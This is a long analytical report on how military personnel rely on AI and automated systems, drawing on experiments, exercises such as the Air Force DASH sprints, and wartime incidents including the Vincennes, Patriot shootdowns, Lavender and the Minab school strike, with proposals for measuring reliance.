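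### Lost points and lost time

Experiments can at least impose small, real penalties. In Porter and Fealing's bullet-sorting experiment, people were generally somewhat more likely to sort by hand when mistakes lost them more points. This suggests caution, though the change was modest given that the penalty increased up to a hundredfold.

Sato and colleagues told half their participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. The threat had no overall effect on performance, attention or trust, although under high workload, people who faced it reported slightly more trust in the automation. Losing an hour may be too mild a penalty to show much about how people make decisions that could kill someone.

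### A 70-metre fall in virtual reality

Hoesterey and Onnasch built a virtual-reality testbed to make participants feel at physical risk without endangering them. Participants work either close to the virtual ground or high above it, and may fall if they make a mistake. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* reports medium to large effects in a test of whether the manipulation worked.

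In a later experiment with the testbed, 65 people repaired transmitters on an imaginary planet, at a height of either half a metre or 70 metres. To reach each transmitter, they had to cross a ramp that certain atmospheric conditions could destroy. They first had to work out the current condition from a set of readings and apply the right protective coating. If they chose wrongly and did not turn back in time, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half.

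All 65 participants had an automated aid. For 31 of them, it narrowed down the possible conditions, and they had to find the answer themselves. For the other 34, it gave the exact diagnosis and the coating to use. Both aids were always right, but participants did not know this and had instructions to always verify the diagnosis. The researchers measured reliance by how many of the necessary readings participants checked.

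People who received a full diagnosis checked more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre. Their checking declined over the course of the experiment, but much less at 70 metres. Trust ratings were about the same at both heights, so a researcher who had only the questionnaires would have concluded that danger made no difference.

The experiment is good evidence that feeling at risk can make people more careful. But the aid never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether danger helps people tell good advice from bad. Participants also had no time limit. The researchers excluded three people who never checked a reading, judging them to be outliers who had ignored the instructions. But there is good reason to keep such people in a study of over-reliance, because an army would worry about them most.

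Participants' sense of risk also declined between the first and last blocks of trials, especially at 70 metres. If soldiers get used to danger in the same way, the caution it produces may not last through a long deployment.

### Following a robot through smoke

A staged emergency can make participants believe, at least briefly, that the danger is real. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each participant first followed a guide robot through a building under calm conditions. The researchers then set off fire alarms, released artificial smoke, and watched whether the participant followed the robot's directions out.

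All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor that the team had expected some people to follow it, but not everyone (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, 2016). In further tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

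The main result is striking despite the small sample. With 26 out of 26, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 87%. For the 13 who had seen the robot fail, it could be as low as 75%, which would still be high.

Everyone in the experiment faced the alarm, so it does not show that the emergency caused people to follow the robot. A group that had to leave a smoke-free building might have followed it just as readily. Some participants may also have guessed that researchers had staged the fire, and gone along with the test as Orne's volunteers did.

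Also, following the robot in the main test may not have been a mistake. Someone in an unfamiliar building might reasonably assume that an emergency robot knows which exits are blocked. The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance, because people could see that the robot's advice was poor and knew another way out.

Earlier, Robinette and Howard, in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, had 15 volunteers evacuate a simulated building on a computer. Simulation is cheaper and safer, but Wagner argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to a real emergency. Wagner, who also worked on the smoke experiment, wants researchers to check simulations against tests with real robots in real buildings.

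### Exhausted soldiers

Armies already put soldiers through severe stress in training, so researchers can study its effects without causing it themselves. In one 53-hour exercise in the heat, 31 officers from an elite US Army unit slept about three hours in total and lost an average of 4.1 kg, mostly water. *The fog of war*, a study of Army Rangers and a second group of military volunteers, reports that mood and cognitive performance declined under combat-like stress.

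Survival school, where soldiers practise evading capture and enduring captivity, is frightening as well as exhausting. Morgan and colleagues studied special forces soldiers during survival training and found a rise in neuropeptide Y, a chemical that researchers have associated with mental alertness. Soldiers whose neuropeptide Y rose more also tended to have a larger rise in the stress hormone cortisol. Soldiers' bodies respond differently to the same course, so the average response may not predict an individual's well.

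These studies measured thinking, mood and physiology, not reliance on AI. They are still relevant because stress that impairs an officer's judgement also changes how much she should rely on a machine. Suppose she identifies 80% of vehicles correctly when rested and 60% after two nights without sleep, while an AI is right 75% of the time in both cases. If their errors are unrelated and each answer is yes or no, she is right in 57% of their disagreements when rested, but the AI is right in 67% when she is exhausted. She should therefore defer to it more often when exhausted. A researcher who saw her switch to the AI's answer more often during the exercise could easily mistake a sensible adjustment for automation bias.

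A fair test would measure the officer's accuracy without the AI under the same stress, using a separate set of images. It would also include planted errors in the AI's advice to show whether she can still recognise them.

### Do high stakes make people cautious?

In most of these experiments, people relied on machines less or checked them more when the stakes rose. The evacuation study is the main exception, and the review by Drnec and colleagues also suggests that people rely on machines more under heavy workload.

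One explanation is that high stakes give people a reason to check, while stress and time pressure make checking harder. People in virtual reality could examine the readings for as long as they wanted, but those in a smoky corridor had to decide quickly, with little to guide them except the robot.

Another explanation is that caution can lead people either to reject the machine's advice or to follow it. The Israeli personnel could avoid killing civilians in the scenario by refusing a strike, so a cautious participant with doubts about the AI would refuse. An air defence operator whose system reports an incoming missile has no such safe choice. If she fears being hit more than she fears shooting down a friendly aircraft, higher stakes could make her follow the system more readily. Lyons and Stokes's result also fits this explanation, since the attack record supported the automated route.

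Both explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which is right. A better experiment would vary stakes and time pressure separately, giving four groups of officers the same advice with the same planted errors. If higher stakes reduced acceptance of bad advice by 20 percentage points when officers had plenty of time, but not at all when they were rushed, researchers would need nearly 800 officers to detect that difference reliably if each made only one decision. They would need fewer if each officer made several. Half of the errors should be false alarms and half missed threats, to show whether officers reject the machine's advice or choose whichever option seems safer.

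### What low-stakes experiments can still show

Researchers have long wanted to test under realistic conditions. A review of combat stress by the US Army's behavioural research institute, ARI, calls for testing new weapons with representative troops in settings like those where the weapons will be used. But nobody can ethically reproduce the most important features of war, so if low-stakes experiments were worthless, researchers could learn very little before a system was used in combat.

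The strongest argument for these experiments is that they can identify causes and compare designs, even if they cannot predict how often something will happen in war. The virtual-reality study gives this argument some support. People who received a full diagnosis checked less than people who received a partial one, by 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres. An engineer who had only the low-risk results, from half a metre, would have correctly identified which aid led to less checking but overestimated the difference at 70 metres. This is weak evidence, however, because people with the partial diagnosis had to check some readings to finish the task.

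Some findings from earlier experiments should hold when the stakes are higher. Planted-error studies show that people sometimes follow bad advice even when the evidence against it is in front of them, and there is no reason to think this cannot happen in war. Beck and colleagues found that people missed more errors when spotting them required knowledge of the accounting rules. Danger might make an officer read more carefully, but it will not give her the knowledge she needs to spot errors of this kind.

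Rates are much less likely to carry over. How often the West Point cadets accepted wrong advice, for example, is a poor guide to how often they would do so under fire. Findings of no effect could also easily change. The AI labels in Dobos and colleagues' filmed shooting task made no detectable difference to 81 Australian cadets, but the cadets might pay more attention to such labels if they were at risk of being shot. A weak correlation between trust and use may not carry over either, if Chancey and colleagues are right that trust matters more when people have something to lose.

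Rankings of designs fall somewhere in between, because a design's advantage may depend on having time to use it. Suppose officers accept 20% of bad advice with a display that explains the AI's reasoning in detail, and 30% with a simple one. Under time pressure, nobody reads the explanations and the crowded screen gets in the way, so the figures become 50% and 40%. An army that chose the detailed display after a quiet trial would have picked the worse one for combat. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information closed the gap between AI and human intelligence, but that benefit may also depend on officers having time to read it.

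Researchers can check whether a ranking of displays holds under pressure by repeating the comparison in a quiet room, then with money at stake, and then during an exhausting exercise. A display that does better by a similar margin each time will probably do better in harsher conditions too. If its lead shrinks at every step, that lead could disappear or reverse in war, where the stakes and stress exceed what an ethics board would allow in an experiment.

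## Observing AI use in military exercises

In an exercise, a unit or staff rehearses its wartime job against a simulated enemy. Participants do not face real enemy fire, but the officers, ranks and deadlines are real. Armed forces hold exercises whether or not researchers attend, so using them to study how a working headquarters relies on AI adds little cost.

Researchers have three main sources: observers who sit with the staff, software logs, and the after-action review, in which participants discuss what happened and why.

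### What each source misses

An observer can notice what users and an AI tool leave out. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which student Army strategists used an AI tool. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and remarked that student proposals had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news. A log of the students' prompts would not have indicated that anything was missing.

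But an observer can watch only a few people at a time, and being watched may change what they do. An officer who normally skims an AI's draft may read every line if an observer is sitting beside her.

Logs can record every participant's queries and clicks, but not why an officer clicked "accept" or what her colonel said just before. It therefore helps to combine logs with other evidence, as Chapa and Cantu (2025) do in *Human-Machine Planning*. A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model during four planning exercises. The vendor's usage data and student surveys showed that the students used it most in the early stages, especially when analysing the mission.

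Usage data alone could not have explained the decline. An artillery officer said he was more eager to use the model when the exercise gave him a job outside his own field, and students often asked each other instead. Those who still used the model in later stages rated its answers higher. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence brought better results. However, students who got poor answers had probably stopped using it, which would raise the average rating even if nobody's answers improved.

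Participants can explain their decisions in an after-action review, but by then they usually know how things turned out. If the enemy ambushed a convoy, an officer who accepted the AI's route may remember doubts she never had. If she accepted it because her colonel was rushing her, she is also unlikely to say so in front of him. Researchers can reduce both problems by collecting private written answers before anyone announces the result.

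### One decision on a shared clock

The three sources are most useful when researchers line them up around a single decision. Suppose an AI recommends the northern route for a convoy and a captain accepts:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Log | AI recommends the northern route |
| 14:02:50 | Log | Captain opens the report on the bridges |
| 14:03:40 | Observer | Colonel tells her to go north because they are late |
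| 14:04:05 | Log | Captain accepts the recommendation |
| 15:00 | Private note | Captain writes that she had no time to compare the routes |
| 17:30 | After-action review | Captain says the staff weighed both routes |

Based on the log alone, the captain seems to have checked the evidence and then followed the AI, but the observer's note suggests she may have been following the colonel.

This depends on accurate times. If the observer's watch is a minute fast, the colonel's remark appears at 14:04:40, after the captain has accepted, and seems irrelevant. Observers can avoid this by taking notes on a device that gets its time from the same server as the AI system.

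Researchers cannot reconstruct every decision this way, so before the exercise starts they should choose which ones to follow, perhaps every route recommendation and a random sample of the rest. If they choose afterwards, they will tend to pick the dramatic failures.

### Fast plans in DASH-1 and DASH-2

The best-known recent trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force ran three in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, software teams had about two weeks to build and test AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat.

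In DASH-1, held in April, the AI tools helped battle managers work out which actions were possible and permissible against a target or other object. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that battle managers first worked through a scenario without AI, then through similar scenarios with the tools. Average decision time fell seven-fold, and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate as the humans. But if everyone worked without AI first, practice could explain some of the gain in speed.

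In DASH-2, held in July, the tools matched weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team running the trials, said human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the AI was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, gave a much lower figure of sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

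The two officers may have been timing different things. Neither figure clearly includes the time a battle manager needs to check the plans and choose one, and that time matters more to a commander. Two vendors' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a person would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but a user who reads only the top few is also relying on the ranking.

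Some of the plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle and said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that a plan might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both descriptions could be true if the human crews made many mistakes too. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

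Judging reliance requires knowing how many of the invalid recommendations battle managers accepted. The Air Force's human-performance researchers collected data on workload and teaming, but the official account includes no figures.

### How DASH-3 arrived at 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, the tools had to produce fuller courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and other support. Crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The AI systems took less than a minute, while humans took about 19 minutes.

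This compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical humans, and the official account gives no scores for the other six. Picking the winner after seeing the scores overstates how good it is. If all seven tools had a true success rate of 85% and each wrote 20 plans, the highest score would typically be about 95%. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

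The humans were also at a disadvantage, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Humans and tools received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages in all, but people forgot some of what they had read, while the winning company had reformatted all the data for its software. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well battle managers do their usual job, although they can also face unfamiliar problems in war.

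Neither article identifies the people who judged the plans or says whether they knew which ones came from AI. This matters because expert scores for plans with no known right answer depend on who the experts are.

Another weakness was that the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as closed airfields, a practice called white carding. DASH-3 may therefore have been a poor test of whether the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one involving infrared weapons and cloud.

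Ohlund also said the team "didn't observe hallucinations". Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition, the 3% of the best tool's plans that failed should probably count. Ohlund may have meant only invented facts, but even then the claim's strength depends on how many outputs the organisers checked and how closely. If they checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

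The best tool probably did outperform these crews on these problems, because a 49-point gap is large. But both percentages measure the quality of plans. They don't measure reliance, because they don't show which plans people chose when they could see an AI's suggestions.

### The claim that trust rose

Henley's article on DASH-3 says that trust in AI "steadily increased" during the event. It supports this with participants' comments, not trust ratings or records of use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said she had been sceptical but came to trust the system more after seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

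Nguyen may well have relied on the tools appropriately, if she corrected the other 20%. But an Air Force public affairs office published her remarks, and officers may feel pressure to praise a system their service is promoting. A few quotations also cannot show how trust changed across the group.

No technical report on the 2025 trials appears to be public, and published accounts of the 2026 trials add little about reliance. In May, the Air Force combined three kinds of tool from different teams in a larger trial called MASH. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force captain said his team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The number and quality of plans rose in the second week, but by then the developers had improved the software and the crews had practised with it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force,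 Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was "ongoing".

Measurement improved at the next DASH, in July 2026. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed runs with and without the vendors' tools in real time, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Vendors and operators could see the measurements for each trial, which helps developers but may also change how people use the tools. The article gives no results. That September, Tucker's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026) still treated the question as unsettled.

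### "The machine said it was okay"

The US Army War College has published more about the problems that arise. In late May 2025 it tried Donovan, an AI system from Scale AI, in a week-long classified wargame. This appears to be the experiment with Army staff at Northern Command that Wilcox and Metcalf mention. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and could not reliably recall earlier exchanges.

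Those findings describe the tool and don't measure how much the staff relied on it. They would still help a researcher design the next game, because an officer who accepts one of Donovan's movement tables without checking it is clearly relying on it too much.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a second game, about the Pacific, on 18 July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using Donovan. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan, which ignored resource limits. The players realised this 30 minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the AI, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

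This looks like the strong form of automation bias, since the players already knew the plan was flawed. But the player may have been excusing the mistake rather than arguing for keeping the plan. A recording of the next few minutes could help determine which explanation is right.

Wilcox and Metcalf also conclude that Donovan's plan anchored the team's thinking and nearly made it lose the game. This is their interpretation, and they do not report how long a team without AI stuck to a flawed first plan of its own. People can get attached to their own ideas too. Wilcox and Metcalf fairly describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential".

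### A brigade order dictated to an AI tool

Three captains on the staff of a 101st Airborne Division brigade describe for the Modern War Institute how the brigade used AI in a large field exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes while software transcribed the talk. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff produced three orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours, and officers devised the courses of action themselves.

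The transcript is an unusually good record of what the humans contributed, but the account of the AI's errors seems to rest on the captains' memory. They list wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (map lines used to coordinate movement), invented names for other map markings, and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. They say the section chiefs caught these errors, but not how many there were.

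The captains could only list errors that somebody noticed, so their account would leave out, for example, a wrong travel time that nobody spotted in the final order. An outside team could look for such errors by comparing the transcript, the AI's drafts and the final orders line by line.

There was also no comparison staff. The captains say their pace was much faster than that of most brigades, but they give no figures for other brigades or for their own staff without AI.

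### Why exercises can mislead

A real enemy who learned that a headquarters trusted its AI would try to deceive the AI, perhaps with decoys. Exercises often have a scripted enemy that carries on as planned, so a staff could follow the AI's advice throughout an exercise without suffering for it. According to an article from the U.S. Army Special Warfare Center and School, many Army exercises still use formats from the wars on terrorism, which are increasingly unsuited to large-scale combat.

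Most exercises are mainly for training. If an AI-drafted order would send a battalion to the wrong side of a river, the people running the exercise may quietly correct it so that the battalion gets its training. The staff then never sees the consequences of accepting the order. Conditions can also be unrealistically favorable for the technology. The brigade at Fort Polk had reliable connections and worked on unclassified systems, and its captains warn that neither may be available in war.

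The presence of vendors also complicates these observations. During DASH-2, developers often sat next to the battle managers, and in MASH they sat directly behind them. People may be more willing to accept a strange recommendation when a developer can explain it on the spot. But the MASH crews were also there to find the tools' faults, so they probably checked more than they would in normal work. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

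Few exercises compare similar staffs with and without AI. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls current US experiments "weakly instrumented" and recommends that every major wargame using AI make this comparison. The proposal is sound, though Scale AI sells Donovan and would benefit from more such games. The proposed measures include planning speed and plan quality, and should also include how often staffs reject bad AI advice.

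Poor records make it hard to learn from one exercise to the next. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Pentagon's central store of wargaming data is full of half-documented exercises.

### Affordable improvements

Alternating planning cycles with and without AI would provide a comparison at little extra cost. The sequence matters because staffs improve with practice. Suppose a brigade staff writes three orders that score 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and AI makes no difference. If the staff uses AI only for the second and third, the AI orders average 75 and the other scores 60, so AI seems to add 15 points. If it uses AI for the first and third instead, the AI orders average 70 and the other scores 70, so AI shows no benefit.

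Comparing two orders from one brigade would not be enough, because the second might be for a harder mission. The next brigade could use AI only for its second order. The Fort Polk captains want brigades to rehearse planning without their tools in case connections fail in combat. Cycles without AI would give them that practice, though commanders may still object that they waste training time.

Alternating cycles with and without AI shows whether it improves the plans or speeds up the work. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers could also plant errors like those real tools have made, such as an invented map marking or a travel time that is 45 minutes short. The people running the exercise would have to know about every planted error and remove it before it could endanger troops moving real vehicles.

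With four planted errors in each AI-assisted order, ten brigades split evenly between the two patterns would face 60 errors in total. If they caught three-quarters of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The true margin would be somewhat wider because the errors are clustered by brigade.

Some other changes cost almost nothing:

- Officers write down their preferred plan before they see the AI's, in a random half of cases. Comparing the two halves would show whether seeing the AI's plan first anchors a team, as Wilcox and Metcalf suspect.
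- Developers stop changing the software for the last two days and leave the room, so that researchers can measure how people use a fixed tool without help.
- Outside experts score human and AI plans in the same format without knowing which is which, and the organisers publish every tool's score.

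## Evidence of reliance on AI in actual war

Wartime records are the only direct check on whether findings from laboratories and exercises hold in combat. They are hard to interpret because nobody asked the operators for their own answer before they saw the machine's, and much of what the public knows about recent cases comes from unnamed officials. For each case, it helps to ask what was observed, who observed it, and whether a rate of reliance can be calculated from it.

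### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system was automation rather than AI in today's sense, but it recorded data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, could compare what the system had detected with what the crew reported.

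The recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members reported that it was descending, and one reported a military signal, which may have come from another aircraft. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and fixation on an expected attack may have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data.

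The crew had accurate readings available but acted on their own mistaken picture, which is closer to under-reliance than to over-reliance. The display contributed to the error because the ship's large screens did not show altitude. One engagement cannot show how often such errors occur, but the recordings at least let investigators separate the machine's output from the crew's reading of it.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

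During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its usual links to headquarters. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

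The crew accepted a wrong label, which is over-reliance. It is less clear whether they showed automation bias, because they had little contrary evidence and almost no time to look for more.

In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to ready, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode. The crew relied on the system by leaving it in that mode. Nobody accepted a recommendation to fire, so a switching rate could not measure this reliance.

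In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the operators' part in these losses, blamed poorly controlled automation and inadequate training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This evidence is more useful than either shootdown alone because it concerns the Army's habits and not just two crews.

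The Board also reported the number of flights at risk, a figure that is rarely reported. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. The friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 engagements, but only about one in 20,000 sorties. Neither figure is a rate of over-reliance, because nobody counted how often crews overruled a wrong classification.

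### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the outlet's findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

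The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

According to the officers, the 10% figure came from the military's own check of several hundred names, so it depends on what the checkers counted as membership of Hamas. It measures the machine's error rate, not the officers'. If the interviews are accurate, the officers' check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian, so they would have accepted nearly all of the wrong names. They also said they were not required to examine why the machine had chosen someone. If so, the army had decided to rely on Lavender, and an individual officer's trust may have made little difference.

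Records of how long each approval took and which files the officer opened could test both sides' accounts, but no such records are public.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report circulated during the Iran war claimed a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Four anonymous sources told them that US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air.

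According to Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to examine intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined classified and open sources and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard report. Officials called off the operation after they looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered that AI had helped to produce it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a special operations analyst with the discovery.

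One source called the report "entirely false", but the journalists could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. No official account confirms the story.

Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That fits if the manifest plainly listed harmless cargo, but if it was ambiguous, the analyst may simply have made a poor judgement with a chatbot's help. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers failed to question their sources long before AI, though AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

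Those who received the report may have relied on AI without knowing it, but the officials who stopped the operation rejected bad advice in time. The incident therefore includes at least one wrong acceptance and one correct rejection, and a tally of "AI failures" would include only the wrong acceptance.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts put the toll as high as 175. By late September, the US government had not formally accepted responsibility, though the head of US Central Command had testified that the incident "correlated" with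 an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

The best-supported cause of the school strike is an outdated record. A preliminary US investigation found that officers had taken the coordinates from data that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

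The dispute is over the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and managing strikes. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and unnamed sources who blamed the people who built the target list. The base had probably been on that list for years, and human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the strike.

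In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who said that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in its recommendations. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying Bloomberg's report, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Its headline overstates AI's role, because Bloomberg's sources also blamed old data and staff cuts. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

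The two accounts are compatible. Humans could have left a bad record in the database, and staff could then have failed to question it because Maven did not flag it. Aviation researchers would call the second mistake an omission error.

Staff were also in a hurry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators cited press reports that staff had ignored the system's warnings of dated target intelligence for "expediency". If so, staff under-relied on a correct alert. The reports are hard to reconcile with the claim that Maven flagged nothing, unless the warnings came from other software or concerned other targets.

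Detailed records could help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What the records might show | Would the strike have happened without Maven? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Staff checked the site properly, but against the outdated database | Probably |
| Over-reliance | Staff skipped checks because Maven had recommended the site or raised no flag | Perhaps not |
| Ordinary haste | Staff skipped the same checks on every target, whatever its source | Probably, at the same pace |

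More than one explanation could be true. Maven may have contributed to the haste, since it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. A tool that adds to haste can make errors more likely even if nobody trusts it too much.

Central Command and Palantir have since changed Maven so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World. This should catch some outdated records. It also gives staff a better reason to trust records that Maven doesn't flag, so researchers should measure whether staff now do less checking themselves.

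### A vehicle that only the software noticed

Investigators can rarely tell what people would have done without AI, but one earlier case strongly suggests that US forces would not have attacked a vehicle without it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

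The journalist Katrina Manson describes Maven's role in a book. If her account is right, the attack would probably not have happened without the software. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if the men were civilians, the mistake was treating it as hostile. Researchers who scored only the detection would count the commander's response as appropriate reliance, so they have to score the decision as well.

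### Why incidents cannot give a rate

Reporters and investigators study incidents because something went wrong. The sample therefore leaves out nearly all of the cases in which people handled advice well. Consider two imaginary units:

| | Unit M | Unit N |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 (10%) | 450 (90%) |
| Accepted errors that become public | 5 | 5 |

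Suppose Unit M is careful and fairly open, while Unit N is careless and secretive. Outsiders see five incidents from each, and in all ten someone accepted bad advice from an AI. They cannot tell from these incidents which unit is safer.

Correct rejections of a machine's advice seldom become known. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov is famous because a nuclear war was at stake, but an analyst who rejects a faulty recommendation to bomb a warehouse will never make the news. An analyst who rejects a sound recommendation usually will not either, so incident reports also understate under-reliance.

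O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets in the first month, and *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article citing Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. These totals are not enough to calculate an error rate, because they leave out every recommendation that staff rejected, and nobody has published how many of the accepted ones were wrong. Dividing one school by 13,000 gives 0.008%, but that is only the frequency of one known disaster.

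Investigators could still learn more from each incident by comparing it with uneventful cases. If they found that nobody had checked recent imagery of the Minab school, for example, they could look at 40 other first-day targets chosen at random. If staff had skipped the check for 38 of them, skipping it was normal practice that day, whereas if they had skipped it for only four, something about the school's case was unusual. Comparing targets that Maven recommended with similar ones that it did not would help show whether the software made staff more likely to skip the check.

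### What militaries could log

To calculate real rates, an armed force would need to record ordinary decisions as well as disasters. For each recommendation, the log should include:

- the AI's exact output, its software version, and the age of the data behind it
- what the operator opened before deciding, and how long she had
- whether she accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation, and who approved her decision
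- whether the next person in the chain knew that AI had contributed.

Reviewers would then judge a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations without knowing what the operator had decided or what happened next. Suppose staff accept 9,000 of 10,000 recommendations, and reviewers check 300 from each group:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong in the sample of 300 | 6 (2%) | 120 (40%) |
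| Estimated wrong in total | 180 | 400 |
| Estimated sound in total | 8,820 | 600 |

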